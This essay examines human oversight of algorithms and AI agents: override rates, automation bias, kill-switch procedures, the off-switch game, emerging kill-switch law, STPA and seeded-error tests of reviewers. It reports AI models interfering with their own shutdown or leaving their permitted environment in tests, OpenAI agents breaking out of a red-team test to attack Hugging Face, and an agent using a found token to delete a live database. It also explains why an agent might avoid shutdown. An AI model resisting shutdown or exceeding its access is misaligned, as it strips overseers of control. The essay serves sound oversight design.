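Override rates vary widely. In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of their software's drug safety alerts.

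Neither rate shows whether people overrode the right cases. Someone has to examine the cases to find out, as Nanji and colleagues (2014) did in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians had overridden 53% of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. That share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. If a hospital made every alert harder to dismiss to reduce the inappropriate kidney overrides, it would also waste doctors' time on allergy alerts they are usually right to override.

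Inappropriate overrides can also harm patients. Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden drug alerts in intensive care and considered 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

In these hospitals, software flags problems with what the doctor proposes, the reverse of the arrangement at the shop. Bail hearings are more like the shop, because an algorithm recommends and a judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These findings depend on statistical estimates of what detained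 defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. They still suggest that the shop should check each reviewer's overrides separately, because an average could hide a reviewer whose overrides improve decisions among others whose overrides don't.

### Ben Green's argument and the child-welfare workers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that most people can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they often override it in the wrong cases. If so, the requirement gives little protection but makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of each decision. That person may also take the blame for a tool that someone else chose.

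Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs for some families, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. They found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

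This contradicts any claim that people always defer to a score. It is weaker evidence against Green, because the workers had advantages that many overseers lack. They had heard the caller's account, which the score left out, and could look up the family's records themselves. The shop's reviewers would have neither advantage if they saw only the agent's summary. Green's proposal would treat the two cases differently, because Allegheny County could have shown evidence that its workers' judgement helped.

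### Automation bias with language models

Researchers have recently planted errors in AI advice to see how many people catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose advice was sound. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so that much training is not enough protection. But the study was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns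 by examining a patient.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. An override form that requires a paragraph of explanation could have the same effect at the shop, where accepting the agent's answer takes one click. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance even better than the correction requirement did, with sceptics catching more errors.

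In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying for right answers and giving immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it. At these rates, the chatbot raises average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Automation bias can therefore coexist with better results overall, which is one reason organisations tolerate it. The bias matters most where wrong answers are rare but the harm from one far exceeds the benefit of a right answer.

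### What experienced users do instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

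Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, in which experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The interpretation fits the data, and the method would be a sensible use of attention.

The figures also fit a less comforting reading. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, so interruptions should rise with automatic approval even if the user pays less attention overall. In a turn with 20 actions, manual approval gives the user 20 chances to refuse. Under automatic approval, the same user interrupts about one turn in eleven, and the figures don't show whether anyone was watching during the other ten.

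Users' reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In about a third of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who found the agent unhelpful had probably left before their 750th session, so the experienced group may always have been more trusting. Higher interruption rates are evidence that users still steer the agent, but nobody has shown that users would catch a harmful command in time.

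### Stopping an agent, step by step

Suppose the shop's manager decides to stop the agent at 2:15. The agent runs as 50 copies, and the control component has authorised 900 refunds since the fault began. Killing only the 50 copies would leave many of those refunds on their way to the bank.

The manager should first block new actions by setting the control component to reject every proposal. This single change covers all 50 copies, even those nobody can reach, as long as no payment can bypass that component.

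The next step is to revoke every key, login and open session the agent could use, in case another route exists. This includes any credentials the agent found for itself, like the PocketOS agent's token. Some access tokens work until they expire, even after they are revoked, because the services that receive them never check with the issuer, so the team needs to know how long those tokens last. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends short-lived credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

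Then the team halts the copies and any agents they have started. Software that keeps services running often restarts a program that stops, so killing copies one at a time may achieve nothing, and the team has to set the number of copies to zero. Sub-agents may be running on another company's servers, and a script that an agent started can keep running after the agent stops. The NCSC also advises being able to cut an agent's network access and its link to the model. Cutting the link to the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a script that is already running can continue without it.

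Stopping the agent does not stop work it has already queued. The job that sends payments to the bank runs separately from the agent. It might still have 350 of the 900 authorised refunds on its list, and it will pay them on schedule unless somebody removes them. An opinion article in Gulf News makes the same point about a business whose agent has passed a payment instruction to another system.

Staff then have to check what has already taken effect. Perhaps the bank has paid 500 refunds, but the connection dropped before it replied about the remaining 50. Staff must ask the bank about those 50 before they cancel or repeat anything. They should also look for effects besides payments, because some customers whose refunds they cancelled may have received a message saying the money was on its way.

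Before the shop restores service, it should save the logs and the agent's state, fix the cause and correct the affected records. The agent can then restart on a small share of requests. In the meantime, the shop can issue pending store credit for small claims and send urgent ones to its reviewers.

An automatic stop must also detect the fault. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to test a monitoring layer outside the agent. When conditions changed during a task, robots continued unsafely in every case without the layer and in 22% of cases with it. That is a large improvement, but real robots and sensors may behave less predictably than simulated ones.

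### Who may stop an agent, and what a missing signal can do

Permission to stop an agent should be easier to get than permission to restart it. A needless ten-minute pause at the shop delays about 70 requests, which does less harm than letting a fault continue while a reviewer looks for the manager. Every reviewer should therefore be able to pause the agent, but only someone who has seen the results of the checks should be able to restart it.

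Responsibility for stopping an agent is less clear when a supplier provides it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should control the switch for AI built into business software. The vendor can stop a faulty model for all customers at once, while the customer knows which of its own services would fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's earlier advice is to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it.

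People may also be asleep or unsure. According to Gulf News, when OpenAI gets one of its most severe monitoring alerts, it pauses the activity in question unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The activity is therefore paused even if they do nothing. An agent that acts every few seconds can still do a lot in 30 minutes, so the shop's automatic limits have to contain the damage until then.

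A heartbeat applies the same idea more quickly. It is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. The dead man's pedal on older trains is a mechanical counterpart, which applies the brakes if the driver's foot comes off it. At the shop, an independent monitor could give the agent permission to act for three minutes and renew it every minute. If the monitor crashes, loses its connection or stops renewing because nobody has acknowledged an alert, the permission lapses and the control component refuses all further actions.

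The heartbeat has to come from outside the agent, because an agent stuck in a harmful loop can keep reporting that it is running. With this design, a four-minute network fault also stops legitimate refunds. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a robot carrying a load near people, a missed heartbeat should hand control to a simpler, better-tested program instead of stopping the system.

### The off-switch game

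In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown or left the environment they had permission to work in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much a human would value it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

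Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the human never makes a mistake, the three choices have these expected values:

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Deferring wins because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

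0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*

This falls to zero when *e* is 3/7, or about 43%. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better to switch itself off. Deferring still beats acting without asking until *e* reaches about 57%.

The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. If a human allowed every good action but blocked only 13.6% of the bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the value of deferring would be about −0.9. The robot should then switch itself off rather than ask that person.

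The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot must have the same goal as the human and be uncertain only about what that goal is. Its 60% estimate and its estimate of the human's error rate must both be correct. Asking the human must have no downside, and the switch must work.

The robot has a reason to defer to the human because it is uncertain about the action's value. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, deferring to a faultless human would gain nothing, and deferring to a fallible one would risk losing that value. This is worrying because an agent that is wrongly certain has no incentive to accept the correction it needs, and coding agents were overconfident about their own work.

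*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) relaxes another assumption by considering a robot that may know things the human doesn't. Even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goals, the robot's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown, because the human might switch it off for lack of information. Current language models may not behave as either game predicts, since nobody trained them to maximise a human's payoff in the way the games assume. The mathematics gives designers a reason to value uncertainty in an agent, but they should still put the switch where the agent can't reach it.

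### What the law and official guidance say

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

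These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in July 2026. The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all or particular users, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as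 slowing a model, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version.

If the Secretary determined that a serious incident had occurred, the department could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and a request left undecided for five days would count as refused. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

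The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, so it may not cover the most obvious example, the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs, but the text doesn't settle the question. In late November, the bill was still in committee.

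California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, it asked officials and experts to assess by 16 November whether state law should require a kill switch and independent checks that it works.

The resulting recommendations go further than the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. California's plan would allow an order on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, whereas the House bill requires that an incident has already occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports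 that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and that a company could ask a court to suspend the order. None of this is law, and although Newsom wanted a vote before he left office, KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes a legislative expert who expects the matter to be left to the new legislature and governor in January.

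The NCSC's advice of 20 August 2026 is more practical and isn't binding. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. Besides the measures for cutting off an agent, the NCSC recommends naming who is responsible for each agent's operation, monitoring agents in real time, and separating an agent's programs from the infrastructure that supports them and runs the model. It also warns organisations against relying only on safeguards built into the model.

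### Whether stop mechanisms should be mandatory

The best argument for a legal duty is that the people an agent harms usually can't shut it down. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it couldn't stop the OpenAI agents that were attacking them. The company that can stop a model may hesitate because it would lose revenue and customers, while much of the harm falls on others.

Lieu adds that governments will intervene anyway, and will do it badly without a procedure. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

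Critics doubt that a universal switch can exist. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security company, compares it to shutting down the internet globally. A provider can stop a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded, and the House bill's revenue threshold would leave out many of those who run them. Technology companies also called some requirements of California's SB 1047 technically infeasible, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a full shutdown capability.

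A shutdown can also do damage. If a hospital, a bank and a power company depend on the same model, stopping it interrupts all three. Someone who steals the credentials for the switch can cause the same disruption deliberately, and a government might threaten a company with a shutdown for political reasons. Green's argument applies here too, because a certified stop button could reassure regulators about a system that should never have gone into use.

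Most of these objections concern the government's power to order a shutdown, and they are good reasons to insist on milder measures, backup systems and quick access to a court. They are much weaker as objections to requiring companies to be able to stop the models they run themselves. Downloaded copies don't make it harder for a provider to shut down its own servers, and a company that can't do so has a problem whether or not the law requires a switch. If companies had to demonstrate the shutdown to an independent examiner, as California's panel recommends, that would also meet part of Green's objection, because a button that stopped the agent but left the payments running would fail the test.

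## How the mechanisms depend on one another, and how to test them

A working stop button is little use to the shop if nobody finds out that the agent has gone wrong. The manager may learn this from a budget alert, an audit, or reviewers who keep refusing the same kind of refund. Each signal comes from another mechanism, so a fault in one mechanism can make another useless even when the other works as designed.

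The confidence threshold determines how many cases enter the review queue. If the number of reviewers is fixed, more cases mean less time for each, and a heavy workload can soon make people less accurate. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes.

The rate limit caps how much the agent can pay out before anyone notices a fault, which gives people time to use the stop mechanism. But if the refunds it blocks go into the review queue, a surge of them leaves reviewers less time for every other case. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it.

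*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that as agents do more of the work, people get less practice at it and gradually become worse at catching mistakes. It is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites is preliminary, but it gives the shop a reason to measure its reviewers' accuracy more than once.

### One day's refunds

Suppose the agent would wrongly pay 200 of a day's 10,000 requests if nobody intervened. The threshold sends 1,000 requests to reviewers, including 120 of those 200. The reviewers catch 70% of the 120, or 84.

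| What happens to the wrong refunds | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The shop pays them without review | 80 |
| A reviewer approves them and the shop pays | 36 |
| A reviewer refuses them | 84 |
| Total | 200 |

The shop pays 116 wrong refunds, which cost about $4,640 at an average of $40 each. It can truthfully say that a human reviews uncertain cases, but the reviews stop only 42% of the errors. That claim would still be true if the threshold had flagged 20 of the errors and the reviewers had caught two.

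Referring more cases won't necessarily stop more errors. If the manager raises the threshold so that the twelve reviewers get 1,500 cases containing 150 errors, they have 2.9 minutes for each case instead of 4. They would have to catch 56% of the errors just to stop the same 84 as before.

The agent's accuracy doesn't determine how much review it needs, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own mistakes. At the shop's volume, that difference would be 960 cases a day, enough to occupy almost eleven reviewers.

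*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for US food benefits. With relatively poor AI detection, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, compared with 25 when they also reviewed some unflagged cases. Perfect detection of the errors the AI could recognise raised these numbers to only 21 and 27, because it still could not detect other types of error. The combined approach was more vulnerable to staff failing to correct a flagged error than to the AI missing one, since flagged cases got no second review. Likewise, nobody looks again at the 36 errors that the shop's reviewers approve unless the shop also audits approvals.

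### Looking for failures with STPA

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyze hazards in aircraft, self-driving vehicles and other systems. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that systems containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, so it isn't enough to look for components that could break, as many older methods do.

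The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. After that, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe, and finally looks for why that might happen.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, use an aircraft's automatic brakes as an example. The brakes can cause a hazard if they don't engage on landing, if they engage during a normal takeoff, if they engage too late after touchdown, or if they release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The same questions apply to the refund agent:

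| Could the action be... | Approving a refund | Stopping the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| missing? | Nobody answers the request, so an honest customer goes unpaid | The alert goes to a manager on holiday, so nobody stops the agent |
| given wrongly? | A reviewer approves a refund to a fraudster | Staff mistake a genuine product recall for a fault and stop the agent |
| given at the wrong time? | A reviewer approves a second refund before the bank has confirmed the first | Staff halt the agent's copies before blocking new actions, and the copies restart |
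| stopped too soon or applied too long? | The approval remains valid after the customer withdraws the complaint | The manager lifts the stop while wrong refunds are still on the payment list |

The last question is meant for actions that continue over time, because the permission an approval creates can last long after the approval is given.

STPA also helps identify missing feedback. In the handbook's example, the brake controller has to respond to a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. The shop's manager has to stop wrong payments, so the manager needs to know which payments are still on their way to the bank. A dashboard that shows only "agent stopped" doesn't provide that information.

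Researchers have started to apply the method to AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) used it on an AI tool for safety analysis and found, for example, that the tool could email a report before validation errors were resolved. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derived a requirement that safeguards always match the deployed model's actual capabilities. If the model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model can do.

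STPA doesn't estimate how often any of these failures will happen, and the analysts can still overlook one. The shop can use the results mainly as a list of things to test.

### Checking for ways around a control

A path check tests whether an action can reach its commit point without passing the control. The shop should list everything that can send money, including the old refund screen, the bulk-import tool and any access keys stored on its servers. It can then try each route in a test account, for instance by submitting a $180 refund without an approval. At PocketOS, a check like this could have revealed the token that let the agent delete the live database.

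People can only try the routes they think of. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) show how a computer can search a model of the system for routes they miss. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. When a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason for the appointment in an email to colleagues. The combination of tools leaked private information even though each one worked properly.

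Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive a rule against such leaks. They described the tools and the rule in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a chosen limit. It quickly found a leak when the rule was missing, but found none once the rule and steps such as user confirmation were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This result applies only to the model, which could omit a forgotten access key or mislabel private data as public. Doshi and colleagues hadn't yet tested the approach in a working agent, so the shop would still need to test the real routes.

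### Seeded errors

The shop can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by putting refunds it knows are wrong into the queue. If the reviewers catch 35 of 50, their catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. At $2 a review, the test costs $100 in reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 cases.

Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds images of weapons or bombs to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1–4%. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. The tests measure screeners' performance and make threats appear more often, which may help screeners notice real ones.

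Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did better on them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. But the screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected images. Seeded errors may therefore be better for comparing performance over time than for estimating how many real errors people catch.

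One reason is that some test images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. The shop's reviewers could likewise learn to recognise test cases that all used the same style of photograph.

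The choice of errors also matters. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by removing information instead of adding a mistake. The shop should therefore include cases in which something is missing, such as a record that the customer returned the item. It can also reuse real mistakes, although those it knows about are probably easier to spot than those nobody has found.

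The test has to take place under normal working conditions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs and asked an AI model to check them. The model caught about a third when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently, but they too are likely to find more errors if they have time to check more facts.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers' performance at normal load with their performance when they have enough time and resources. If the shop's reviewers catch 70% of errors in their normal work and 95% without time pressure, the workload is probably the problem. If they catch only 72% without time pressure, they probably need better information or training. The shop should also include some valid refunds in the test, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every seeded error.

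### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

Seeding errors in the review queue doesn't test the 9,000 refunds a day that bypass it. To check these, the shop can have an auditor carefully review a random sample of 100 each day. If 80 of the 9,000 are wrong, the error rate is about 0.9%, and the auditor should find about one error a day, or about four if the rate rises to 4%.

A single day's result can mislead. With an alarm set at four errors, the shop would get a false alarm about once in eleven weeks at the old rate. At the new rate, it would have a 57% chance of an alarm on the first day and a 92% chance within three days. In those three days, it would pay about 840 more wrong refunds than usual, worth $33,600. The audit can detect this drift but is too slow to catch a runaway agent.

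These figures assume that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who caught only 70% would find fewer than three a day even at the 4% rate. Auditing 100 cases at 4 minutes each takes 400 minutes, and the twelve reviewers have only 320 minutes to spare, so the shop would need to hire someone or refer fewer cases.

Together, audits and seeded errors let the shop estimate the figures in the refund example. The audit provides the estimate of 80 errors that nobody reviewed. If the reviewers correctly refused 84 refunds and their catch rate is 70%, they received about 120 wrong ones and approved 36. Because the catch rate could be 13 percentage points higher or lower, they could have approved anywhere from about 18 to 63.

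### Stop drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and stopped acting. It also recommends testing agents together. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were supposed to work separately, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

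The shop could run all 50 copies of its agent on test orders and stop them while some are partway through a refund. Staff would then try every credential, look for other agents or scripts still running, and check that the next scheduled payment run sends nothing. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving agents a time limit, so that any still running after the stop eventually shut down.

Some drills should begin with a simulated fault instead of an order to stop, because people may take longer to respond than the agent takes to shut down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but ending the run took another two and a half hours. If a refund agent ran for that long from start to finish, it could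 pay out $336,000 at the shop's limit of 20 refunds a minute and $100 a refund. With the $10,000 hourly budget, the loss would be about $30,000. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, so OpenAI had more to gain from shortening the time between review and shutdown.

### What everyday measures can show

Approval rates, override rates and review times are easy to collect, but they don't directly measure how many errors people catch. In the refund example, reviewers correctly refuse 84 of 1,000 cases, so they approve 91.6% if they make no wrongful refusals. Suppose the approval rate rises to 95.8%. The reviewers may have become half as good at catching errors, or the agent may have sent them half as many. A seeded test would show which of these happened.

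An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. A high override rate doesn't show that people overrode the right cases, as with the hospital drug alerts, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining individual cases as well as the rates.

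Review times can reveal reviews that were too quick to be real, such as those averaging 1.2 seconds at Cigna, but a longer time doesn't show that the reviewer was careful, because they may have been confused or doing something else. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how carefully people think they checked an agent's work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed a planted defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises what seems to be the same experiment, in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. Participants felt confident even when they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

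### Testing reviewers covertly

Reviewers need to know that the shop uses test cases, but not which cases are tests. The airport screeners that Buser and colleagues studied knew about the monitoring. If people suspect that a particular case is a test, they may check it more carefully than usual, so the shop should spread its test cases through normal work.

A test must not cause the harm it is meant to measure. If a reviewer approves a refund request planted as a test, the system has to block the payment, but it must not reveal the test before the reviewer decides. Tests can also distract people from real problems. A baggage screener who spots a fake weapon added to an X-ray image has to examine the bag again without it, in case there is a real one.

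The results may not be precise enough to judge individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were usually enough for a first indication of performance. When the results have consequences for the screener, they recommend a higher standard, which took an average of 214 tests to meet. If the shop seeded five cases a day among its twelve reviewers, each would need about two years to reach 214. The shop can use the results much sooner to decide whether the whole team needs more time or better information, but it shouldn't discipline someone for missing two cases out of four.

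### What AI companies have published

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research found no published test of the human reviewers at leading AI companies who check what AI monitors flag. Apollo's own tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools covered only the automated reviewers. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. By contrast, US regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples whose correct results the regulators know but the laboratories don't.

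At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week. After further automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50. Even if they judged all 50 correctly, Anthropic would learn little about how many problems the earlier steps had missed. In its August experiment, Anthropic used seeded errors with paid testers, but it has published no equivalent figure for the staff who review its own agents.
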